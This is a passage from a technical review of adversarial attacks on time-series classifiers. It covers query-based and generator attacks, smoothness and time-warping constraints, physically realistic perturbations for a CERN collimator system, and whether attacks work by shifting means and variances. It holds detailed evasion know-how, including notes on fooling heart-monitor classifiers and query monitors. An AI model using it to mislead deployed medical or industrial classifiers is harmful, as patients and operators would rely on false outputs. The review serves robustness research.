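|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with real gradients | 22.7% | 21.6% | 58.0% | 47.7% | 58.0% | 41.6% |
| Substitute model | 2.3% | 6.8% | 33.0% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| SPSA | 14.8% | 19.3% | 98.9% | 40.9% | 51.1% | 45.0% |
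| AutoZOOM | 18.2% | 19.3% | 100.0% | 56.8% | 67.1% | 52.3% |
| BlackTreeS | 26.1% | 27.3% | 100.0% | 60.2% | 73.9% | 57.5% |

The recurrent networks also resisted PGD, which uses exact gradients, so poor gradient estimates can't be the only reason they were hard to fool. Oddly, attacks that estimate gradients beat PGD. PGD was probably poorly tuned, and the printed BlackTreeS algorithm clips each step rather than the total perturbation, which may have allowed BlackTreeS larger changes. BlackTreeS's lead over AutoZOOM on each recurrent network is only seven of the 88 test series.

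Searching for the best positions to change helps the attack. When Ding and colleagues chose positions at random instead, the average success rate fell from 57.5% to 27.5% on the UWave dataset, from 70.3% to 50.3% on Climate, and from 93.8% to 82.3% on Eye. Changing few positions also made the attack harder to detect. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal series, flagged 14% of the series altered by BlackTreeS and 92% of those altered by AutoZOOM.

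Ding and colleagues describe how the number of queries BlackTreeS needs grows with the length of the series, but they don't report measured totals. With their settings, their formula gives about 330 queries per search. SPSA and AutoZOOM used 100 random shifts per step, so BlackTreeS may not need fewer queries than they do. For comparison, *Prior Convictions* (2018) reports averages of roughly 600 to 2,900 queries per successful attack on image classifiers.

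Some query attacks need only the predicted label. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from an input that the classifier gets wrong and move it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. In tests by Wang and colleagues on LSTMs, HopSkipJump changed 83.2% of labels, more than PGD did with gradients (76.8%). On ECG200 it changed 74%, the same as the classifier's accuracy, so it probably flipped every label that was initially correct. These attacks were untargeted and had no fixed budget, which helps explain why the LSTMs look much weaker here than in Ding and colleagues' experiments. HopSkipJump took about 12 seconds per series, compared with 0.13 seconds for PGD.

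Repeated queries can reveal an attacker. *Blacklight* (2020), a monitor for image classifiers, detects streams of nearly identical inputs. When it rejected the queries it flagged, none of the five attacks tested could finish within 100,000 queries. Researchers have since evaded monitors of this kind by adapting their attacks.

### Training a generator

*GENADA* trains a network G that takes a series and outputs a perturbation in one pass. During training, the perturbation is δ = ε · tanh(G(x)), which keeps it within the budget ε. After training, the attack uses only the sign of each output, so every point moves by exactly ε, as in FGSM. An iterative version applies several smaller perturbations in turn.

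The trained generator can produce perturbations without gradients, but training it requires them because each step backpropagates through the target classifier to determine how the perturbation should change. A third version avoids this by learning to imitate stored BIM perturbations, but those must first be made using gradients. The paper describes its setting as black-box, which is accurate only once the generator has been trained.

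The one-pass generator changed 79% to 97% of predictions on Strawberry (spectra of fruit purées), 71% to 87% on GunPoint, and 19% to 66% on PowerCons, depending on the network under attack. All three datasets have two classes. The generator beat BIM in three of the nine combinations of dataset and network. Each figure is the best result from several generator designs, so the figures overstate how well a typical design performs.

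*GENADA* finds that its generators produce perturbations faster than the gradient attacks, but that comparison leaves out training. Performance levelled off after 10 to 100 passes through the training data. GunPoint has 50 training series, so training takes 500 to 5,000 gradient computations, enough to run ten-step BIM on 50 to 500 series. A generator therefore saves time only if the attacker targets many series.

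### Starting from the model's own mistakes

In TSFool, Wang and colleagues' attack on recurrent networks, the attacker looks for series that the network misclassifies even though they resemble their true class. To find them, the attacker builds a simplified model of the network, a table of probabilities for moving from one internal state to another given the next input value. If the simplified model labels a series correctly and the network doesn't, the series shows a weakness in the network.

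The attacker then takes the nearest correctly classified series of the same class and moves it toward the misclassified one until the classifier is about to change its label. Adding a little noise in the same direction changes the label. Repeating this last step with different noise gives a batch of altered series from each pair.

On ten UCR datasets, TSFool succeeded with 87.8% of the series it generated and took 0.023 seconds for each. But it chooses which series to attack, whereas the other methods attacked the whole test set, including series already misclassified. On the series TSFool had chosen, HopSkipJump reached 83.2% and the best gradient attack 84.3%. When Wang and colleagues made TSFool attack every test series, its success rate was 83.9% and its perturbations were more than twice as large. Some results also rest on very few original series. All 80 altered GunPoint series succeeded,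 but they came from at most ten pairs because the network had misclassified only ten test series.

### Which attackers are realistic?

| Method | Data the attacker needs | Access to the target classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation network | Unlabelled series of the same kind | One label per series |
| BlackTreeS | The series to be altered | Class probabilities, with hundreds of queries per search |
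| HopSkipJump | The series and a misclassified starting point | Labels, with many queries |
| GENADA | Labelled training series | Gradients, or stored perturbations made with them |
| TSFool | Labelled series, some misclassified | Output at every time step, or internal states |

Label-only access is a realistic assumption for a mass-produced medical device such as a heart monitor. An attacker can buy the same device and test it privately, without rate limits or query monitoring. If the device displays only "normal" or "irregular", BlackTreeS won't work, but HopSkipJump or a substitute model still could. A diagnostic service that accepts uploaded recordings is better protected because, as Ding and colleagues note, such services often limit or charge for queries.

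An industrial classifier trained on one plant's machines is harder to study from outside, because an attacker can't buy a copy and may find little similar data. The experiments with transformation networks avoid this difficulty by giving the attacker half of the archive's test set, which comes from the same source as the training data. An insider could have such recordings, and perhaps also the model file, which would let them compute the gradients.

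The access TSFool needs depends on the product. If the network reports a label continuously or accepts recordings of any length, anyone who can query it can obtain its intermediate outputs. If it accepts only recordings of a fixed length and returns a single label, the attacker needs access to its internal states. *GENADA*'s training is realistic mainly when the manufacturer has used a public model.

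All five methods also need the complete series before they can alter it, so they don't suit an attacker tampering with a live vibration sensor, who has to change each value before the next one arrives. An attacker could use them on a stored heart recording intercepted on its way to a classifier, where even HopSkipJump's 12 seconds may not matter.

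## How do attacks keep the altered series plausible?

A maximum-norm budget limits how far each point moves, but it lets neighbouring points move in opposite directions. With ε = 0.1, one point can rise by 0.1 and the next fall by 0.1, which changes the gap between them by 0.2. Few people would notice this in a noisy recording, but on a smooth curve whose neighbouring points differ by 0.01, it creates a step about twenty times the usual size. The perturbations (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) have the same maximum and Euclidean norms, but the first only raises the curve, while the second makes it jagged.

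Gradient attacks tend to add sawtooth patterns to the series. FGSM's perturbation switches between +ε and −ε whenever the gradient changes sign. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attribute the sawtooth patterns they saw to clipping in BIM, which leaves the perturbation at +ε or −ε at many points. A smaller ε makes the patterns harder to see but lowers the success rate.

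### Smoothness

An attack can keep the altered series plausible by smoothing the perturbation with a moving average. Han and colleagues built the smoothing into the search, so that the attack could compensate for what the smoothing removed. The attacker adjusts a raw list of numbers, passes it through five weighted moving averages between 5 and 19 points wide, and adds the average of the results to the heart recording. PGD then updates the raw list using the gradient for the smoothed version. The attack changed the label of 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly.

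Two clinicians almost always placed these altered recordings in the same class as the originals, which is unusually direct evidence that the alterations did not change the true label. However, the clinicians compared each altered recording with its original, and they might have agreed less if they had diagnosed the altered ones alone.

The attack in *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) penalises roughness, defined as the variance of the differences δₜ − δₜ₋₁ between successive values of the perturbation δ. A constant shift or a steady ramp of any steepness scores zero because its differences are all equal, so a low score doesn't guarantee a small change of shape. The attack reached its target class 99.9% of the time.

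Pialla and colleagues' smooth gradient method (SGM) minimises

−μ · KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + α‖δ‖₂ + λ Σ |δₜ − δₜ₊₁|.

The first term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to reward class probabilities that differ from the original ones. The second penalises the size of the perturbation, and the third penalises differences between its neighbouring values. For the sawtooth (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), the sum in the third term is 0.6, and for a constant shift it is zero. A sudden jump from −0.1 to 0.1 adds 0.2 to the sum, as does a gradual climb between those values, so the third term penalises repeated reversals more than isolated steps.

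Pialla and colleagues tested SGM on InceptionTime with the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, setting all three weights to 1. Overall, it changed about as many labels as BIM and slightly more than the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its perturbations usually had a smaller Euclidean norm than BIM's. Removing the third term gives their plain gradient method, GM, which succeeded more often than SGM on almost every dataset. Smoothing therefore made the attack less successful, and on the two datasets where they varied λ, larger values led to fewer successes.

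They also tried two defences. The first was a small FCN trained to tell altered series from originals. Its accuracy was 62.0% for BIM and 54.5% for SGM, where guessing would give 50%. SGM's smooth perturbations were harder to detect, but the detector did poorly on both attacks.

The second defence was to add SGM-altered series to the training set. SGM's success rate then fell on 122 of the 128 datasets, including 72 where it fell to zero. That result applies to an attacker who keeps the same penalty weights. In a separate test on undefended networks, lowering α made more attacks succeed, so an attacker facing the retrained network could try accepting larger perturbations.

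Pialla and colleagues checked whether the altered series kept their true classes. On RTD, a dataset of digits that people drew in the air, SGM changed 82.9% of the predicted labels, yet the altered digits they plotted still look like the originals. For datasets that people can't read, they tested the altered series with a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses dynamic time warping. They name 18 datasets where it gave most altered series the same class as before, and three where it put every altered series into a single class. The result on those three looks more like a failure of the test than a real change of class. The test is also fallible because attackers have fooled this kind of classifier too.

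### Time alignment

Euclidean distance exaggerates small delays. The series x = 0, 0, 2, 0 and z = 0, 2, 0, 0 have the same peak one step apart, and the Euclidean distance between them is √8, or about 2.8. The distance between x and a series with no peak, 0, 0, 0, 0, is only 2.

Dynamic time warping, which allows for such delays, fills in a table whose cell (i, j) holds the lowest cost of matching the first i points of x with the first j points of z:

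C(i, j) = |xᵢ − zⱼ| + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }.

| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 2 | z₃ = 0 | z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | **0** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ = 0 | **0** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₃ = 2 | 2 | **0** | 2 | 4 |
| x₄ = 0 | 2 | 2 | **0** | **0** |

The bold cells show the alignment with the smallest total distance. The first two zeros of x both match z₁, the peaks match each other, and x₄ matches the last two zeros of z. The total distance is the value in the final cell, 0. If the peak in z were 2.5 instead of 2, the distance would be 0.5.

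Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, base an attack on the dynamic time warping distance. Recomputing this distance at every gradient step would be slow, since a series of 1,000 points needs a table of a million cells and the attack takes up to 5,000 steps. They instead choose a random alignment path at the start and keep it fixed. The dynamic time warping distance is the smallest total difference between matched points along any path, so limiting the total along the fixed path also limits the distance. Different random paths usually lead to different altered series.

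The attack combines a Carlini-Wagner term, which pushes the target class ahead, with

α₁ · (cost along the chosen path) − α₂ · (cost along the diagonal).

The diagonal path matches each point with the point at the same position in the other series, as Euclidean distance does. Subtracting the distance along this path favors changes that are large in Euclidean distance but small after warping.

The main advantage of a warping limit over a Euclidean one is that it allows more changes. The diagonal is one of the possible warping paths, so every series within a Euclidean limit is also within the corresponding warping limit. A series with a shifted peak may be within only the warping limit. With full access to the network, the attack always made it predict the target class on the five multivariate datasets in the main experiments. The attack also fooled many networks trained to resist Euclidean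 attacks, although its success rate was 50% or lower on some other datasets.

Allowing more changes also makes it easier for an attack to alter a series' true class. Belkhouja and colleagues argue that warping preserves classes better, because the classes in one simulated dataset form tighter clusters when distance is measured with warping. But their own accuracy figures weaken this argument. If series that are close under the warping distance usually shared a class, a nearest-neighbour classifier using that distance should do well. On the Epilepsy dataset, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 95% for a convolutional network. This doesn't prove that the attack changes true classes, because the nearest neighbour may lie outside the attack's limit.

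Sometimes timing determines the class. Han and colleagues note that people read heart recordings partly by the interval between beats. Warping can lengthen a flat stretch between two beats while keeping the measured distance near zero, so it could make a regular rhythm irregular. Belkhouja and colleagues exclude the most extreme alignment paths, after finding that one produced a visibly different series, but they didn't ask anyone to relabel the altered series.

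### Place and frequency

Gu and colleagues restrict where the attack acts and how quickly the perturbation oscillates. Their attack, SFAttack, works as follows:

1. For each class, find the shapelet, the stretch of a series that best separates that class from the others.
2. Compute the gradient and scale the parts inside and outside the shapelet separately, giving the outside part a tenth of the weight.
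3. Use the discrete cosine transform to write the perturbation as a sum of slow and fast waves. Remove the slowest quarter and rescale the rest to the original Euclidean size.
4. Take a small step and repeat, ten times in all.

Imperceptibility was measured by Euclidean distance, dynamic time warping distance and the size of the low-frequency part of the perturbation. The table gives results for InceptionTime on an ECG dataset, for the full attack and for versions with some parts removed.

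| Attack | Success rate (%) | Euclidean distance | Warping distance | Low-frequency part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.1 | 14.8 | 217 | 5.8 |
| SGM | 82.1 | 15.8 | 209 | 5.2 |
| SFAttack | 82.6 | 13.3 | 167 | 2.4 |
| SFAttack, random stretch instead of shapelet | 81.9 | 15.3 | 204 | 3.1 |
| SFAttack, no frequency limit | 82.5 | 14.7 | 186 | 5.4 |

The distances are useful only for comparison, because a single series could not reach a Euclidean distance of 13 within the stated budget of 0.25. SFAttack's success rate averaged about 83% across three datasets and three classifiers, compared with 81% for both PGD and SGM. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), PGD beat SFAttack on the LowVar dataset (84.6% to 78.1%) and the SeqComb-UV dataset (50.2% to 46.0%).

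SFAttack and SGM treat almost opposite kinds of change as inconspicuous. SFAttack's frequency filter keeps the sawtooth that SGM penalises most heavily and removes the constant shift that SGM's smoothness term ignores. Which of these changes is less visible probably depends on the series. Fast oscillations could be hard to see in engine noise but would stand out on a smooth coffee spectrum.

Gu and colleagues didn't test their altered series on people. An attack that removes low frequencies was also bound to score better on the low-frequency measure, and none of the three measures shows that the true label is unchanged. The shapelet is the stretch that best distinguishes the classes, so an attack concentrated there may be more likely to change the true class than one of the same size elsewhere.

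### Editing the timing of pen strokes

An online handwriting recogniser reads the path of a pen tip as a series of coordinates. Adding noise to the coordinates makes the strokes look shaky. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) describes an attack that leaves most of the points where they are and changes when the pen reaches them.

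One attack first estimates how strongly each point supports the network's decision. It then inserts a new point halfway between the two adjacent points that support the decision least, and deletes the non-endpoint that supports it most, so the series keeps its length. The attack repeats these edits until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Suppose a pen moves along a straight line through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Inserting 0.5 and deleting 3 gives 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The ink forms the same line, but the third value has changed from 2 to 1. A small limit on the change at each time step would forbid this edit but allow visible shaking.

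Tamura and colleagues created attacks on one convolutional network and tested the altered characters on other networks without further adjustment. The table shows accuracy on a dataset of 3,755 Chinese characters.

| Attack | Convolutional network attacked (%) | Recurrent network (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| BIM | 53.5 | 89.6 | 90.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.7 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
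| Timing edits | 29.2 | 53.6 | 47.9 |

The timing edits transferred far better, but the attacks had unequal budgets. BIM could change each coordinate by at most 0.03, while the edits had no such limit.

People read handwriting from the ink, so comparing images of the ink is a better test of whether the true label still holds than comparing the series. On a similarity score where 1 means identical images, the edited lowercase letters averaged 0.81, compared with 0.63 for BIM and 0.78 for Carlini-Wagner. The edits change the ink somewhat, since deleting a point on a curve cuts the corner. Tamura and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

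### What the sensors could produce

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* bases its limits on the altered series on the equipment. At CERN, a bent crystal steers stray particles into an absorber, and a network uses readings from two beam-loss monitors to classify whether the crystal is at the right angle. At that angle, losses usually fall at the crystal and peak at the absorber.

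The researchers identify two sources of disturbance. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, while fluctuations in the beam affect both together. They therefore write the perturbation at time t in channel c as

δₜ,c = σ_c (0.10 uₜ + 0.02 vₜ,c),

where σ_c is the channel's standard deviation and all the u and v values lie between −1 and 1. They chose 0.10 and 0.02 as cautious upper limits after examining noise in normal recordings. Each channel can move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the two movements can differ by only 0.04. A single limit of 0.12 on each channel would let one rise while the other fell, a difference of 0.24. Those opposite movements are also what reveals a correctly aligned crystal, so the shared term helps to protect the true label.

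The preprocessing rules out some other changes. The system z-normalises each window of data and then adds zeros at the front to reach 630 points. Changing one value after normalisation makes the window's mean nonzero, which no real signal could produce. A real signal also could not alter the added zeros. The researchers therefore perturb the raw signal and compute gradients through the normalisation and padding.

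The table shows the share of 296 test windows whose label PGD failed to change, first as reported by the attack software and then after a check against the real pipeline.

| Allowed changes | Reported (%) | After the check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and separate noise, added to the raw signal | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| One limit of 0.12, with correct preprocessing | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| One limit of 0.12, applied after preprocessing | 9.5 | 76.7 |

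Attacks on the preprocessed data make the network look almost defenceless, but most of them fail in the real system. The second row is lower than the first even after the check, probably because the check covers the padding and each channel's limit but not the relationship between channels.

The true label should stay the same under this approach, because sensor noise can't rotate the crystal. But experts assigned the labels by reading the curves, and the researchers didn't ask experts to read the altered ones. The perturbations are also realistic in size, but their pattern is unlikely, because ordinary noise rarely shifts hundreds of points in the directions that most mislead a network.

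An attack can also be physically possible and still be obvious. Chen and colleagues designed perturbations to be injected into a live heart recording. They allowed for an unknown starting time and removed the frequencies that heart monitors filter out, and the attack succeeded 99.64% of the time in simulation. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) describes an attack with real hardware, but the added noise was prominent enough to make a specialist watching the trace suspicious.

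## Do attacks succeed because they shift means and variances?

An attack can change the mean and variance of a series but succeed for another reason. The shift is the cause only if the attack moves these statistics far enough to matter, the classifier responds to them, and restoring them brings back the original label. Most of the evidence is against this explanation for the mean and standard deviation of a whole series, but the question is still open for the statistics of short stretches.

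### How far can an attack move them?

Adding a perturbation δ to a series shifts its mean by the average of δ. No δₜ is larger than ε in magnitude, so the mean moves by at most ε, and it moves that far only if every point shifts by ε in the same direction.

The variance follows the formula

σ²(x + δ) = σ²(x) + 2 cov(x, δ) + σ²(δ).

The covariance, cov(x, δ), is positive if the perturbation mostly raises the high points and lowers the low ones. Its absolute value can't exceed σ(x)σ(δ), so the new standard deviation differs from the old one by at most σ(δ). Every δₜ lies between −ε and ε, so σ(δ) is at most ε, and the standard deviation also changes by at most ε.

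An attack that can change each point of a normalised series by up to 0.1 could raise the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, but only in special cases, such as a series that alternates between −1 and 1. If the values follow a bell curve, pushing every point 0.1 away from the mean raises it to about 1.08. A gradient attack sets the sign of each change to raise the loss, not the variance. If those signs are uncorrelated with the series, the standard deviation rises by about half a percent, to √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005.

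The same changes affect the windowed standard deviation much more in a flat stretch. If it starts at 0.02, uncorrelated changes of ±0.1 raise it to √(0.02² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.10, a fivefold increase. A smooth perturbation that stays constant across the stretch would shift the local mean and leave the windowed standard deviation at 0.02.

Whether a shift can change the label depends on how far apart the classes are. If one class has a standard deviation of 1, another has 2, and a classifier puts its threshold at 1.5, no attack with a budget of 0.1 can fool it. A classifier that relied only on such coarse statistics could be quite robust.

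The slope of a series is also hard to change. Henderson and Fulcher found that linear trend is the key difference between classes in synthetic_control, one of the datasets that best resisted attack in 2019. A feature set without a slope measure reached 65.7% accuracy on it, while the others averaged 98.1%. A perturbation that moves each value by at most 0.1 can change the total rise of the best-fitting line by at most about 0.3, whereas a normalised straight line rises by about 3.5. If ResNet relied on the trend, that would help explain why the dataset was hard to attack.

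### Splitting an attack into a mean shift and a remainder

For a linear classifier, we can calculate how much of an attack's effect comes from the mean. Suppose the series in the earlier linear example is normalised, and 60 of the 100 weights are +0.05 and 40 are −0.05. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 still lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.2, but the mean falls by only (60 − 40) × 0.1 / 100 = 0.02.

Any perturbation is the sum of its average, δ̄, and a remainder rₜ that averages zero. The change in the score splits in the same way:

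Σ wₜδₜ = δ̄ Σ wₜ + Σ wₜrₜ.

The weights sum to 60 × 0.05 − 40 × 0.05 = 1, so the mean shift accounts for 0.02 of the fall. The remainder can be split again by separating the part that only stretches or shrinks the original series.

| Part of the perturbation | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Offset of −0.02 | −0.020 |
| Shrinking the series by 0.6% | −0.002 |
| Everything else | −0.478 |
| Total | −0.500 |

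When all the weights have the same size and a share p of them is positive, the mean shift accounts for (2p − 1)² of the effect. That is 4% here, 64% if 90 of the 100 weights are positive, and 100% if they all are. A mean shift can therefore account for nearly all of an attack's effect, but only when nearly all of the classifier's weights have the same sign.

Training a linear classifier on normalised data does not change its sensitivity to a constant offset. Each step of ordinary gradient training adds some combination of the training series to the weights, and every normalised series sums to zero, so the sum of the weights keeps its initial value. If that value is not zero, the classifier still responds to an offset, and an attacker who edits normalised values directly can exploit this.

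### What renormalising undoes

An attacker who tampers with the data before normalisation loses that option. If a is positive, the series ax + b has mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ. Normalising it gives

(ax + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ,

which is the normalised original. Any pure offset or rescaling disappears completely.

In the example with mixed weights, renormalising the attacked series moves its score only from −0.20 to −0.18, so the label stays wrong. If all 100 weights were instead +0.05, with a constant term of 0.3 to keep the starting score the same, the attack would shift every point by the same amount, and renormalising would return the score to 0.3.

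The CERN experiments, in which the deployed system normalises every window, come close to running this test on a real network. In one configuration described in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, PGD attacked a simplified system that normalised each altered window with the original window's mean and standard deviation, so shifts in these statistics could help the attack. The researchers then passed the altered windows through the real normalisation. The attack appeared to change the label of 66 of the 296 test windows (22.3%), and 39 (13.2%) remained changed after this check.

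Most of these attacks therefore did not need a change in overall level or scale. The 27 failures are harder to interpret, because an altered window that barely crosses the boundary between two classes may cross back after any small adjustment, whether or not a shift in its mean caused the misclassification.

PGD changed 48 labels when it took the normalisation into account from the start. The drop from 66 suggests that freedom to shift the mean and standard deviation helps the attack somewhat. But both figures come from one software library, and the same normalisation-aware attack changed 61 labels in another, so the choice of software made nearly as much difference as the normalisation.

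### Do classifiers rely on the mean and variance?

A classifier can learn from a series' mean and variance only if they differ between classes. In *Never a Dull Moment*, Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023) trained linear classifiers on only the mean and standard deviation of each series in the UCR archive, using 30 different splits of each dataset. The classifiers beat chance on 69 of the 128 datasets and classified every test series correctly on two.

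One of the two datasets, GunPointOldVersusYoung, records the horizontal position of an actor's hand. The younger actor has a shorter arm, so the hand's position has a lower mean and varies less. The other, InsectEPGRegularTrain, records the voltage in a circuit that connects an insect to its food, and each class has its own typical voltage. In both cases, a change in calibration could mislead the classifier even without an attacker.

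The count of 69 probably overstates how often the two statistics are informative. The DiffTW study found 70 archive datasets already normalised, which leaves at most 58 where the mean and standard deviation should differ much between series. Incorrect normalisation, as in ECG200, could account for some of the excess, and so could unequal class sizes. If chance means one divided by the number of classes, a classifier can beat it on an unbalanced dataset by always guessing the most common class.

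Adding the catch22 features to the mean and standard deviation raised accuracy by an average of 33.7 percentage points across 124 datasets, so those two statistics are usually a poor substitute for information about shape and order. But Henderson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on 45 of the datasets. They also tried to identify people with schizophrenia from brain scans of 166 participants. The means and standard deviations of 82 brain regions gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 67.5%. Adding catch22 reduced it to 63.6%, perhaps because the classifier then had 1,968 inputs and too few people to learn from.

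These experiments measure what the data contain, and a neural network trained on the same data may use something else. But the experiments can rule out some explanations. If every series has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, no classifier can learn to separate classes by those two numbers. Most of the archive is normalised this way, yet Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' attacks lowered ResNet's accuracy by averages of 43 and 57 points. Learned reliance on the overall mean and variance can't explain most of that loss.

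Classifiers' reliance on means and variances is most plausible on raw datasets. The same perturbation budget can be large for one of these datasets and small for another, so an attack study would have to report, for each dataset, the shift in the mean relative to the gap between the classes' means.

Normalisation leaves other simple statistics intact. Henderson and Fulcher normalised every series in 124 datasets and compared six sets of time-series features with a baseline of 101 quantiles, which describe the distribution of values but ignore their order. The quantiles beat all six sets on PigArtPressure, OliveOil, EthanolLevel and Meat. A network could learn to use this information too. An attack can move each quantile by at most ε, because the k-th smallest value can't change by more than the largest change to any point. As before, whether that is enough to change the predicted class depends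 on the gap between the classes.

Local statistics also survive. Middlehurst and colleagues report that the time series forest, which relies on them, is significantly more accurate than nearest neighbour with dynamic time warping. In EthanolLevel, which contains light spectra of spirits, the spectra vary most in visible light, but an interval in the near infrared is most informative about alcohol content. A convolutional network can compute a local mean with a filter as simple as (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Attacks therefore more plausibly work by shifting local statistics than those of the whole series.

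### Does added variance cause the errors?

Random noise can be used to test whether attacks succeed by raising the variance. Moving each point up or down by ε at random raises the variance about as much as an FGSM perturbation uncorrelated with the series does. If the extra variance misled the classifier, the two should cause similar numbers of errors.

Attacks don't succeed because they shift means and variances. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* compares PGD with random-sign perturbations under the same budget, a tenth of each series' range. The target was a transformer, a network that relates every time step to every other. An attack succeeded if the transformer gave a correctly classified series one particular wrong label, chosen at random.

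| Dataset | PGD (%) | Random signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 84.6 | 1.4 |
| SeqComb-UV | 50.2 | 2.7 |
| SeqComb-MV | 74.5 | 9.0 |
| ECG | 94.6 | 9.3 |

The pattern of the perturbation matters far more than the variance it adds. The comparison is a weaker test of the mean, because random signs nearly cancel and leave the mean almost unchanged. It also doesn't count errors that produced some other wrong label.

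Attacks can apparently succeed without shifting the mean. A constant offset is the lowest-frequency component a perturbation can have, so an attack that avoids low frequencies also avoids shifting the mean. SFAttack removes low-frequency components entirely and still did about as well as PGD in Gu and colleagues' tests.

*Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapted autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles a delayed copy of itself, to compare the original series with a delayed copy of the attacked one. The attack included a penalty on this correlation, and a setting k controlled which delays the penalty emphasised. Across the 128 UCR datasets, attacks on InceptionTime became gradually less successful as the emphasis moved to longer delays. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that networks depend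 more on fast, local changes than on slow, global ones.

That inference is indirect, because the penalty changes the attack but doesn't measure how the network uses information. In a more useful experiment, they next penalised the slow components of the perturbation from SWAP, the attack that promotes the second-ranked class. The table gives the share of all attacked series that ended up misclassified and the average Euclidean size of the successful perturbations.

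| Network | SWAP: success (%) | With penalty: success (%) | SWAP: size | With penalty: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 73.6 | 73.8 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| LSTM-FCN | 72.6 | 72.9 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| MACNN | 58.0 | 59.4 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| TS2V | 65.1 | 65.3 | 1.36 | 0.86 |

Success rates hardly changed, but the perturbations became 30% to 44% smaller. So much of what SWAP normally adds at low frequencies, including any offset, seems unnecessary. But Li and colleagues didn't report the means of the attacked series, and their penalty discourages offsets without forbidding them. Any penalty on the perturbation may also shrink it. Penalising its overall size reduced the InceptionTime figure only to 0.94, but the two penalties may not have been equally strong.

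Fast oscillations also explain only part of why attacks succeed. When Li and colleagues put a smoothing layer in front of InceptionTime, it still misclassified 69.8% of series under the frequency-penalised attack. A layer that added white noise reduced this to 66.7% and raised the average size of a successful perturbation from 0.74 to 1.02. Li and colleagues also conclude, citing TS2V, that networks built to use global information resist attacks better, but their results give this little support, because without a defence SWAP succeeded less often against MACNN than against TS2V.

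### Means and variances inside the network

ResNet also computes means inside the network. Its class scores depend only on the average outputs of its last 128 filters, so an attack can't change the label without shifting at least one of those averages. This follows from the network's design and doesn't show whether the mean of the input changes.

A perturbation can change the average output of a network's filter without changing the input's mean. Adding 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 to four zeros, for example, leaves their mean at zero. The filter (−1, 1) turns the altered values into −0.2, 0.2, −0.2. Networks usually replace negative outputs with zero, which leaves 0, 0.2, 0. The average output has therefore risen from zero to about 0.07.

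In *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers, computing the mean and standard deviation of the outputs of each channel in a hidden layer for each image. They argue that attacks probably make the means vary less from image to image, lower the average variance within a channel, and make those variances more alike.

Wang and colleagues assume that each attacked example is a weighted average of the clean ones, which they consider reasonable for networks that already have some robustness. Averaging pulls values together, so the means of the attacked examples should be less spread out than those of the clean ones. They prove that all examples would collapse to a single point after infinitely many averaging steps, and infer that a real attack probably moves them in that direction.

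The assumption that an attacked series is a weighted average of clean ones fails for attacks on the values of normalised time series. Every clean series has mean zero, so any weighted average of them does too, but the attacked series in the linear example has a mean of −0.02. Across a whole dataset, the spread of the means rises from zero, the opposite of what the argument implies. Uncorrelated changes also raise the variance within a series instead of lowering it.

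The predictions may still hold in hidden layers, where measurements support them. In a network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a 100-step PGD attack narrowed the spread of both the channel means and the standard deviations, while the centre of the means barely moved. But any attack that moves examples toward the boundary between classes would pull their features together, so the narrowing could be a result of the attack's success rather than its cause.

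Wang and colleagues built a defence on this finding, called Feature Statistics with Uncertainty (FSU), which randomly changes the statistics of each channel. If z is an output of a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ, FSU computes

μ̂ = μ + α e₁ S_μ,  σ̂ = σ + β e₂ S_σ,  ẑ = σ̂ (z − μ)/σ + μ̂.

S_μ and S_σ are the spreads of the means and standard deviations across the images processed together, e₁ and e₂ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and α and β set the strength of the random changes. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the random draws change these to 2.3 and 0.4. An output of 3, which was two standard deviations above the old mean, becomes 2.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 3.1.

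The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ranges cover 15 combinations of α and β.

| Network and use of FSU | Attack | Without FSU (%) | With FSU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, FSU throughout | None | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| Ordinary training, FSU throughout | FGSM | 15.6 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary training, FSU throughout | PGD, 10 steps | 5.3 | 69.0 |
| Trained on attacked images, FSU added at test time | Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | 81.0 |
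| Trained on attacked images, then fine-tuned with FSU | PGD, 100 steps | 50.4 | 50.7 to 51.7 |
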